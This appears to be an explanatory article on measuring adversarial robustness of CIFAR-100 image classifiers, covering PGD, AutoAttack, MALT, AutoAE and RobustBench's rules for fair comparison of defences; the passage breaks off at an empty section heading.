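# Measuring adversarial robustness on CIFAR-100 and comparing defences fairly

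## What robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 means

CIFAR-100 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 classes. Researchers use it to train and test image classifiers, programs that give an image one label from a fixed list. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created it together with a sister set, CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 500 training images and 100 test images for each CIFAR-100 class, or 50,000 and 10,000 in total. CIFAR-10 has the same totals but only ten classes, so each of its classes has 5,000 training images. The CIFAR-100 classes are also grouped into 20 superclasses of five similar classes each. For example, the trees superclass contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow.

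Both sets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a larger collection that researchers at MIT and New York University scraped from the web using nouns as search terms. The search terms were unreliable labels, so the CIFAR team paid students to check the candidate images for each class and remove those that didn't match. MIT withdrew the parent collection in 2020 because it contained derogatory category names and offensive images, and asked researchers to delete their copies (The Next Web, 2020). CIFAR-100 has stayed in use and is now a standard benchmark for testing whether a classifier can withstand deliberate attack.

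### The attacker and the allowed changes

High accuracy on ordinary photographs is almost no evidence of high accuracy under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with a standard set of attacks, includes an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network for reference. This network labels 94.78% of the unmodified test images correctly, but 0.0% after an attacker alters them. The alterations are slight enough that a person would still give each image its original label.

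An altered image of this kind is an adversarial example. A network $f$ assigns a score to every class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a perturbation $\delta$ (a small number added to each pixel value) produces an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the rules allow. That set, together with what the attacker knows, makes up the threat model.

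The usual set of allowed changes on CIFAR-100 is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε = 8/255. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Within this ball, the attacker may change every number, but none by more than 8/255, about 3% of the range. Some papers use ε = 0.031, roughly 7.9/255, which makes the test slightly easier, and RobustBench marks their entries.

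The budget is this small because the correct label should stay the same everywhere inside it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopt the limits for this reason in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard. They also acknowledge that resistance to such perturbations is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. An attacker can leave the ℓ∞ ball by rotating the picture or shifting its colours, and a score at 8/255 gives no assurance against those attacks.

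A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute how the output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, or prepare perturbations on a substitute network and hope they also work on the target. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) attacked one CIFAR-10 network both ways, with 20 attack steps each time. The network labelled 88.64% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 87.60% when the perturbations came from an ordinarily trained substitute, 70.14% when they came from a substitute with its own defence, and 49.14% when the attacker used the network's own gradients. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker, so a robustness figure measured without that assumption is hard to compare with those on its leaderboard.

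### A worst case and its upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy asks for the correct label at every point of the allowed region. For $n$ test images (10,000 on the full test set) it is

$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta)_c=y_i\Big].$$

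The bracket equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so the minimum is 0 if any allowed perturbation causes a wrong prediction. Since $\delta=0$ is an allowed perturbation, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can compute that minimum exactly for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard for ℓp balls even with a single-layer network, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. What researchers do in practice is run an attack $A$, a search procedure that returns one perturbation $\delta_i^A$ per image, and count the images that survive:

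$$\mathrm{RA}_A(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta_i^A)_c=y_i\Big]\;\ge\;\mathrm{RA}(f).$$

The inequality holds for every valid attack, because the minimum over a region cannot be larger than the value at any point in it. An attack can miss an adversarial example but cannot produce a false one, since anyone can run the perturbed image through the network and check the answer. Any robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a lower number from a valid attack always replaces a higher one.

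Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for individual images, that no allowed perturbation changes the label. Occasionally this bound is close to the upper bound from attacks. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with 32.24% provable robust accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures, though it labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly. Croce and colleagues point out that for most networks the provable figure is far below the true robust accuracy, especially if the network was not trained for certification, so they leave lower bounds out of the benchmark.

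A weak attack gives a loose upper bound, which makes a network look more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. They then attacked both with PGD-10, which takes ten steps of projected gradient descent. Each step moves the pixels in the direction that raises the network's error and pulls them back into the allowed region. The first network scored 24.41% and the second 28.72%. Under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that is now the usual test, the first scored 20.27% and the second 10.42%, which reversed their ranking.

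One of the four attacks in AutoAttack uses no gradients. On its own, it reduced the accuracy of the network that PGD-10 had overrated to 12.15%, less than half its PGD-10 score. An attacker with less information should not do better than one with more. When this happens, the likely cause is gradient masking, which means that harmful perturbations still exist but the gradients no longer help an attacker find them. For the other network, the gradient-free attack and PGD-10 gave nearly the same accuracy. PGD-10 was a fair first estimate for that network but badly wrong for the overrated one, and the two cases could not be told apart from the PGD-10 scores alone.

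### Training against an attack

Most serious defences on CIFAR-100 are forms of adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has already perturbed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

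$L$ is the training loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. For each batch, the training program runs several steps of PGD on every image, then updates the weights using the perturbed versions. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training. This helps explain why researchers in the field so often use 32-pixel images.

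The training problem has the same weakness as the evaluation because PGD only approximates the inner maximum. A network can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by making its gradients useless to the particular attack used in training.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed the best-known variant, TRADES. They start from an identity: robust error equals natural error plus boundary error. An image counts against the network either because the network mislabels it without any attack, or because the network labels it correctly but some allowed perturbation carries it across the decision boundary. TRADES gives each part its own term. In the form that later papers use,

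$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The cross-entropy term CE rewards the correct label on the clean image. The Kullback–Leibler term KL measures how far the predicted probabilities shift between the clean and the perturbed image, regardless of the correct label. The weight β (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ) sets how much KL counts relative to CE.

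A toy example from the same paper shows why natural and robust accuracy can conflict. Points lie on a line, and their correct labels alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer is useless, but it is more robust because its error is 50% with or without an attacker.

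The same trade-off is milder on real images. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s (small convolutional networks) on CIFAR-10 and tested them with a 20-step PGD attack. Raising the weight β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points, from 26.53% to 44.68%, and lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points. Raising β from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 more points, to 50.64%, and lowered clean accuracy by another 5, to 81.72%. Networks reported as "TRADES" in two papers can therefore be quite different, depending on the β used in each.

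On CIFAR-100, the choice of β also affects whether a weak attack can measure robustness reliably. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable when PGD-10 accuracy exceeded accuracy under the gradient-free attack by at least 8 points. Across three batch sizes, all 30 runs were unstable at β = 1, compared with one in 30 at β = 6. They found the problem more often on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. A researcher who tunes β by PGD-10 alone may well settle on a low value that seems to improve clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

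### How hard CIFAR-100 is

Reading a CIFAR-100 result requires three more terms. WideResNet-*d*-*w* is a convolutional network with *d* layers and *w* times as many channels as a basic design, so WideResNet-70-16 is much larger than WideResNet-28-10. Mądry and colleagues found that resisting attacks takes considerably more capacity than classifying clean images, so size matters. Extra real data means photographs from outside the 50,000 training images. Synthetic data means training images made by a generative model, sometimes tens of millions of them.

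In April 2026, the highest AutoAttack scores on RobustBench were 42.67% for CIFAR-100 and 73.71% for CIFAR-10. These figures exclude one MeanSparse entry on each list. Its listed AutoAttack score is higher, but other attacks have since lowered its robust accuracy to below the leader's.

These two leaders differ in network size and in the amount of synthetic data. The 2023 paper *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* allows a cleaner comparison because it has an entry on each list with a WideResNet-70-16 and 50 million synthetic images. The following figures split the errors of these two entries as Zhang and colleagues do, in percent of test images.

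| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Wrong without an attack | Correct, then lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 6.75 | 22.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22 | 42.67 | 24.78 | 32.55 |

The gap between the two robust accuracies is 28 points. About 18 of those points come from the CIFAR-100 network's lower accuracy on unattacked images. The other 10 are additional losses to the attack, even though the CIFAR-100 network has fewer correct predictions to lose. The attack overturns 43% of them, compared with 24% on CIFAR-10.

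Part of the difficulty is the number of classes. An attacker succeeds by pushing any wrong class above the correct one, and CIFAR-100 offers 99 wrong classes where CIFAR-10 offers nine. Many are close neighbours. Little separates an oak from a maple at 32 by 32 pixels, and where the evidence for the correct class is slight, a small perturbation is enough to outweigh it. (A few images also carry wrong labels, which penalises even a perfect classifier.)

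The other part of the gap arises because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training photographs per class, compared with 5,000 on CIFAR-10. The network therefore has far fewer examples from which to learn what an oak looks like across seasons and camera angles, let alone across every perturbation of each photograph. Synthetic images raise robust accuracy on both datasets but don't close the gap, since 50 million images average 500,000 per class on CIFAR-100 and 5 million on CIFAR-10. It is unclear how much of the 28-point gap each cause explains, because the datasets differ in both respects.

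### What it takes for one defence to beat another

Papers on CIFAR-100 typically claim that one defence beats another, and support the claim with the robust accuracy of each. This claim raises two questions that need separate evidence.

The measured robust accuracies of two models are both upper bounds on the true values, so they reliably rank the models only if the attack came about equally close to the worst case on both. The twin networks of Li and colleagues show how badly this comparison can go wrong when only the random seed changes. The remedy is to run more attacks, including attacks designed for the particular defence.

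Even perfect measurement would not show whether the method explains the difference between two scores. The 2023 paper in the table above also has a WideResNet-28-10 on the CIFAR-100 list, again trained with 50 million synthetic images. It scores 38.83%, while the larger WideResNet-70-16 scores 42.67%. Anyone who tested defence A on the larger network and defence B on the smaller one could therefore report a lead of nearly four points for two equally good methods. Extra data, longer training or a lucky seed can have the same effect. Attributing a difference to the method requires a matched comparison, in which the architecture, data, training budget and evaluation are the same and only the method differs.

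## How the standard attacks work and where they differ

Almost every attack on a CIFAR-100 classifier uses gradient ascent. The attacker picks a loss function that is high when the network is wrong, computes how the loss responds to each of the 3,072 pixel values, and changes the image in the direction that raises the loss, in one or more steps. Attacks differ in the number and size of their steps, in the loss they use, and in whether they target a particular wrong class. On CIFAR-100, the loss and the target class matter much more than the steps.

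### One step and many steps

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2014. It takes a single step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The sign comes from the shape of the ℓ∞ ball. If the loss were exactly linear around the image, with gradient $g$, a perturbation δ would raise it by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, so the attacker raises the loss most by moving every pixel value the full ε in the direction given by the sign of $g_i$. The loss then rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, which can be large even though each pixel value contributes little, because the sum runs over 3,072 of them.

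Real networks are only roughly linear over a distance of 8/255, so the best direction at the original image may be a poor one further out. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{(k+1)}=P_{\mathcal S}\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here η is the step size and $P_{\mathcal S}$ is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region. For the ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each pixel value to its allowed range. A pixel value that starts at 100/255 can range from 92/255 to 108/255, so if a step moves it to 110/255, PGD resets it to 108/255. A second clip keeps all values between 0 and 1.

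An attack run starts at the original image or at a random point in the allowed region. A restart repeats the run from a new random point, and the image counts as broken if any run succeeds. In papers, the number after the attack's name is the number of steps, so PGD-20 takes 20 steps.

The user has to choose the step size η, and a bad choice can weaken the attack considerably (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). Croce and Hein also found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so a high step count is poor evidence of a strong attack.

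The one large CIFAR-100 network that Croce and Hein tested was less sensitive to step size. It is a WideResNet-28-10 that Dan Hendrycks, Kimin Lee and Mantas Mazeika had pre-trained on other images. The six versions of PGD used three step sizes between ε/10 and 2ε, each with and without momentum (a share of the previous move added to the next), and all had 100 steps and five restarts. Robust accuracy was between 32.76% and 33.17% under all six. AutoAttack lowered it to 28.42%, so tuning the step size would have recovered very little of what PGD missed.

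### What the loss rewards

Most PGD attacks climb the cross-entropy loss. Write $z_1,\dots,z_{100}$ for the network's class scores, known as logits, and $p_i$ for the probabilities computed from them. The loss is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

Every term in the gradient has a factor that shrinks to zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant can push $p_y$ towards 1 without changing any prediction or making the network more robust. If the constant is 100, a lead of 5 over the nearest rival becomes a lead of 500, and the rival's probability is about $e^{-500}$. This is too small for the usual 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores it as zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

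Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with nearly this problem. It labelled 81.30% of clean images correctly, and all six versions of PGD on the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 78.94%. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack made the same kind of PGD far more effective. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 40.22% without this rescaling.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's margin loss avoids the probabilities altogether:

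$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y)=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y.$$

It is negative while the prediction is correct and positive once it is wrong, so it follows the decision directly. Multiplying the logits by a constant still multiplies the loss, however, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle defeat this loss too. They proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

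where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Take a correct class with logit 8 and rivals with logits 6 and 4. The DLR loss is −(8−6)/(8−4) = −0.5. If someone multiplies all the logits by 100, it becomes −200/400, which is still −0.5, while the margin loss goes from −2 to −200. Adding a constant to every logit changes nothing either, because both the numerator and the denominator are differences. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because the second-largest would give exactly −1 for every correctly classified image, and a constant loss has no gradient.

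On the pre-trained CIFAR-100 network, PGD at its best reduced accuracy to 32.76% with cross-entropy, 31.70% with DLR and 30.56% with the margin loss. The margin loss was the strongest there, but Croce and Hein prefer DLR because its failures are milder. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness on several datasets, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

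### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack fixes all of these choices in advance, which removes the temptation to tune them (or the failure to do so). Its first attack is Auto-PGD, or APGD, on the cross-entropy loss. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to carry a pixel value from one edge of its allowed range to the other. With 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step size if either condition holds:

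- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved since the previous check, and APGD did not halve the step size at that check.

After halving its step size, APGD returns to the best point found so far. The early steps therefore search widely across the allowed region, and the later ones refine a promising point. Each update combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move.

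This rule spares the user a decision, but on CIFAR-100 it adds little strength. With five restarts, APGD on cross-entropy left the pre-trained network with 32.83% accuracy, making it a slightly weaker attack than the best hand-set PGD. APGD did better across the whole collection of 43 networks, beating the best of the six PGD versions on 32.

The second attack is APGD on a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

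$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}.$$

The new denominator keeps the ratio from becoming constant when the target is the third-ranked class, as it would with the old denominator. APGD runs 100 steps targeting each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.

Targeting has a large effect on CIFAR-100. Untargeted APGD with DLR and five restarts reduced the pre-trained network's robust accuracy to 31.66%, while the nine targeted runs reduced it to 28.48%. This is probably because an untargeted run moves towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, even if the boundary with that class lies outside the allowed region. The targeted runs make the search try other classes.

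FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, instead searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The image counts as broken if that perturbation is no larger than ε. At each step, FAB treats the decision boundary as flat and moves toward the nearest point on it. The original version considers the boundaries with all wrong classes at once, so it needs the gradient of every logit, which takes too much time and memory with 100 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version, again with nine target classes.

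The last attack, Square, uses no gradients. It recolours a randomly placed square of pixels, submits the image to the network and keeps the change if the loss has risen. The squares shrink as the search proceeds, and the search is limited to 5,000 submissions. Square is usually the weakest of the four, but it still works when a network's gradients are useless.

Croce and Hein ran each attack separately on two CIFAR-100 networks, the pre-trained WideResNet-28-10 and a smaller PreActResNet-18 from Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The compute figures are counts of forward and backward passes through the network, taken from *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024).

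| Attack | Most passes per image | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 200 | 33.02 | 20.57 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 1,800 | 28.48 | 18.98 |
| FAB, targeted | 2,727 | 28.74 | 19.24 |
| Square | 5,000 | 34.26 | 23.57 |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 9,727 | 28.42 | 18.95 |

Targeted APGD alone breaks nearly every image that the four attacks break between them. Out of 10,000 images, the other three attacks broke only six that targeted APGD had missed on the larger network, and only three on the smaller one. FAB and Square account for almost four fifths of the maximum computation, and running them is best seen as a safeguard against networks on which APGD fails.

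### Why the combined score is lower

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in the order of the table. It skips images that the network mislabels without any attack, and runs each later attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones. Since one success is enough to break an image, leaving out broken images saves time without changing the score.

The following example uses ten images and invented outcomes. The network mislabels images 1 and 2 before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 80%.

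| Attack | Images it would break alone | Score alone | Images it receives | Newly broken | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 3, 4, 5 | 50% | 3 to 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 40% | 6 to 10 | 6, 7 | 30% |
| FAB, targeted | 3, 6, 7 | 50% | 8, 9, 10 | none | 30% |
| Square | 3, 8 | 60% | 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 20% |

Targeted APGD, the strongest single attack, leaves 40% of the images unbroken, and the full AutoAttack combination leaves 20%. Square breaks the fewest images of the four attacks, but it is the only one that breaks image 8. If the other attacks had broken only images that targeted APGD also broke, AutoAttack would have scored 40% too. On the two real CIFAR-100 networks, targeted APGD alone breaks almost all the images that AutoAttack breaks.

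### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because so many published defences had later failed. They tested it on defended networks from papers at recent machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. Where they couldn't get the original weights, they retrained the network with its authors' code. Their main test covered 49 deterministic networks, which always give the same output for the same image. They used identical attack settings throughout and the full test set for every dataset except ImageNet, which contains larger photographs.

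AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 networks. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network whose original paper used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the reported accuracy.

Only two of the 49 networks were trained on CIFAR-100, and both kept most of their published robust accuracy. The pre-trained WideResNet-28-10 fell from 33.5% to 28.42%, and the PreActResNet-18 fell from 28.1% to 18.95%.

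These two drops probably have different causes. APGD on cross-entropy, the part of AutoAttack most like ordinary PGD, lowered the pre-trained network's accuracy to 33.02%, close to the published figure, so the rest of the drop comes from a better loss and from targeting. The same attack lowered the PreActResNet-18 to 20.57%, more than seven points below its published figure, and the rest of AutoAttack removed less than two points more. Two attacks on the same type of loss differ so widely here that something besides the attack seems to have changed, perhaps the saved copy of the network. On a CIFAR-10 network from the same paper, APGD on cross-entropy came within one point of the published 58%. The PreActResNet-18's nine-point drop on CIFAR-100 therefore probably overstates how weak the original attack was.

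The sample is also limited because several authors didn't reply or couldn't provide a network or code, and some of the published figures come from only part of the test set. Still, published robustness was too high in 48 of 49 cases, so it is hard to dispute that it was usually overstated. Two networks are too few to establish how large the overstatement typically was on CIFAR-100.

### PGD scores against AutoAttack scores

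Many CIFAR-100 papers report PGD-20 next to AutoAttack, and some report only PGD. The gap between the two results varies by network.

With cross-entropy loss, the best of Croce and Hein's PGD versions gave the pre-trained network a robust accuracy 4.3 points above its AutoAttack score, and the PreActResNet-18 one 1.5 points above. These runs used 100 steps and five restarts, so PGD-20 from a single start would usually leave a somewhat wider gap. Switching PGD to the margin loss narrows the gaps to 2.1 and 1.3 points with no extra computation.

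The pre-trained network leads under both attacks, but its lead shrinks from 12.3 points under PGD to 9.5 under AutoAttack. This 2.8-point change would have reversed the order if the two networks had been only two points apart under PGD. Many of the improvements that papers claim are smaller than 2.8 points.

Larger reversals also occur. PGD-10 and AutoAttack scores differed by 4 points for one of Li and colleagues' twin networks and by 18 points for the other. The evidence for a larger group of networks under one pair of attacks comes from CIFAR-10, where Croce and Hein tested 25 networks at ε = 8/255. The network with the best AutoAttack score (59.53%) ranked only fifth under APGD with cross-entropy. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the four networks ranked above it to between 0% and 37%.

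A PGD-20 table is fairly safe for ranking two ordinary adversarially trained networks ten points apart. It can't support a claimed difference of one or two points, and it can be badly misleading when a new method changes the loss or the size of the logits.

### Ninety classes without a targeted attack

AutoAttack targets nine wrong classes per image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves 90 of the 99 on CIFAR-100 untargeted. An untargeted attack may still end up in one of those 90. AutoAttack limits the number of targets to save compute. Targeted APGD takes 200 passes per target, so trying all 99 classes would take 19,800 passes for each surviving image, about twice the maximum for the whole of AutoAttack.

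Whether the omission matters depends on how well the logits identify the easiest target. Melamed and colleagues argue that they are an incomplete guide, because a high logit shows only that a class is close behind in score. The attacker also needs to know how fast the gap closes as the image changes. Their method, MALT, ranks each class $j$ against the predicted class $\ell$ by

$$s_j=\frac{z_j-z_\ell}{\|\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_\ell\|}.$$

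The numerator is the gap in logits, and the denominator is how fast a change to the image can close it. The ratio is negative, and the best targets are those closest to zero. Suppose class A trails by 2 with a speed of 1, and class B trails by 3 with a speed of 3. Class A has the higher logit, but its boundary is about two units away, while class B's is only about one. For a linear classifier, Melamed and colleagues prove that this ranking always finds the class reachable with the smallest ℓ2 perturbation. For a real network under an ℓ∞ budget, it is a rule of thumb that works if the gradients at the original image still roughly hold at the edge of the allowed region.

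MALT computes this score for every wrong class on CIFAR-100, picks the best nine and runs APGD with the targeted DLR loss against each. Melamed and colleagues tested it on four networks from RobustBench.

| Network | AutoAttack | MALT | Extra images broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang) | 42.67% | 42.66% | 1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Wang) | 38.83% | 38.79% | 4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Cui) | 39.18% | 39.18% | 0 |
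| WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal) | 36.88% | 36.81% | 7 |

RobustBench lists MALT's figures as the best known for both Wang networks. Its figure for the smaller one is 38.77%, two fewer robust images than the paper reports. The paper's stricter counting may explain the difference. APGD is partly random, so a repeat run can break an extra image by luck. Melamed and colleagues therefore counted an extra image only if the successful target class was not among the nine that AutoAttack tries.

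A correction of at most seven images in 10,000 is too small to affect any comparison between defences. MALT also broke every image that AutoAttack broke on these networks, and ran about 3.5 times as fast. Even on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the corrections were no larger than 0.06 points. This is good evidence that the choice of nine targets does little harm on adversarially trained networks. It isn't conclusive, because MALT also attacks only nine classes, and no attack in this test targeted all 99.

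### A different mix of attacks

A broader check is to change the mix of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduces AutoAE, a method that builds a set of attacks automatically. Starting with an empty set, AutoAE considers every candidate attack at several step counts and adds the one that breaks the most additional images per step. It repeats this until no addition helps or the total reaches 1,000 steps. For ℓ∞, the candidates included both forms of APGD, FAB, an attack on the margin loss and another targeted attack.

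Liu and colleagues built their ℓ∞ set of attacks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using an adversarially trained network that ranked only 49th on its leaderboard. They then applied their sets unchanged to 45 stronger defences, including the top five on the CIFAR-100 list in January 2022. If a set had been overfitted to its training network, it should have done badly in this test.

AutoAE did slightly better than AutoAttack. On the leading CIFAR-100 defence, the Gowal network in the table above, it lowered robust accuracy from 36.88% to 36.86%, a difference of two images. Across all 45 defences, it did worse than an existing set of attacks only once, on a CIFAR-10 network, so it matched or improved on AutoAttack on all five CIFAR-100 defences.

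One of Liu and colleagues' results doesn't fit this pattern. On a CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ2 budget, robust accuracy was 64.40% under AutoAE and 67.68% under AutoAttack, a difference of 328 images. On each of the other 14 networks in that group, the two attacks differed by at most 0.1 points. Either AutoAttack is unusually weak on the first network or the AutoAE figure needs checking.

The RobustBench leaderboard entry for the Gowal network doesn't include MALT's or AutoAE's result. In April 2026, it still listed 36.88% as the best-known robust accuracy, although MALT had reduced accuracy to 36.81%. The best-known column therefore omits some published attacks.

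### What a fixed set of attacks can establish

An image that survives AutoAttack has withstood only four particular searches. On ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks, those searches seem to miss very little. MALT and AutoAE use different methods, yet their scores are within a tenth of a point of AutoAttack's on every CIFAR-100 network for which both scores appear above. AutoAttack's settings never change, so results from different papers on such networks are also directly comparable if the attack was run correctly.

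AutoAttack's score can be too high for defences built in a different way. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network whose unusual activation function makes its output jump abruptly as the image changes. Its published robust accuracy was 52.4%. FAB broke no images, but targeted APGD lowered accuracy to 32.34%, Square to 20.44%, and the full AutoAttack combination to 18.50%. When Croce and Hein gave Square twice as many submissions and ten restarts on 500 of the images, accuracy fell to 8.0%. AutoAttack had already shown that the defence was weak, but its 18.50% was probably still about ten points too high.

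The standard version also doesn't suit randomised defences, which give different outputs for the same image. FAB stops at or very near the decision boundary, where a small random change in the network can undo its success. In three of their nine tests, Croce and Hein therefore left FAB out and averaged 20 gradient computations at every APGD step. The other six tests used networks from a single paper. For those, they ran the ordinary attacks on the version in which randomness has little influence and reused the perturbed images on the other versions. All nine tests, again on CIFAR-10, gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. An unmodified AutoAttack score is therefore weak evidence of a randomised defence's robustness.

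AutoAttack is a fixed, public set of attacks, so a defence can do well against it, by design or by accident, without being robust. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. If a defence has an unusual component, the evaluator still has to build an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence.

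## What the RobustBench leaderboard shows

AutoAttack is dependable on ordinary adversarially trained networks but less so on unusual ones, so RobustBench, which relies on it, restricts which networks it accepts. It also publishes a lower score when somebody reports a stronger attack. The networks on its CIFAR-100 list have therefore all faced nearly the same test, but they differ in so many other ways that their ranking is a poor guide to which training methods work best.

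### How a network gets onto the list

Croce and colleagues accept a classifier only if it meets three conditions. Each excludes a type of defence that tends to defeat the standard attacks even when it adds no real robustness.

The gradients of the output with respect to the image must not be zero in general. If a network first rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, a small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. An attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but has to choose that approximation separately for each defence, which is hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues also know of no competitive defence that relies on zero gradients alone.

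The network must also be deterministic. Randomness makes the attacker's gradient estimates noisy, and averaging over many runs doesn't always solve this. Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define, because the network may label the same perturbed image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. This condition excludes most diffusion-based purification, in which an image generator cleans the input before the classifier receives it. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, note that such defences have scored well under AutoAttack but depend on randomness and take at least tens of times as much computation per image.

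Finally, the network must not run an optimisation loop before it answers, such as one that repeatedly adjusts the incoming image until it meets some criterion. To compute a gradient, the attacker would have to work backwards through every pass of the loop, which would take a great deal of computation or be impractical.

These rules exclude some defences that work. In the project's documentation, Croce and colleagues are generally suspicious of the excluded types of defence, but they name methods with provable guarantees as an exception. They concede that the rules may bias the list and promise to relax them once reliable standard tests exist for the excluded types. Until then, they prefer a narrower list to one with badly inflated scores.

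Anyone submitting a network must have a public paper describing the method and share the trained weights with the maintainers, who then run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a network without its weights if the submitters have run AutoAttack, but they mark the result as unverified and can remove it later.

This independent run matters because authors' own tests have often been too weak, as Croce and Hein found when they re-tested 49 networks. An earlier project, RobustML, had no standard attack and relied on outsiders to test the listed defences, but they didn't do so often enough to keep it current. RobustBench starts with a standard attack and invites outsiders to improve on it. All 38 networks on the CIFAR-100 list can be downloaded, so anyone with the computing power can try a stronger attack on them.

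### Two robustness columns and a warning flag

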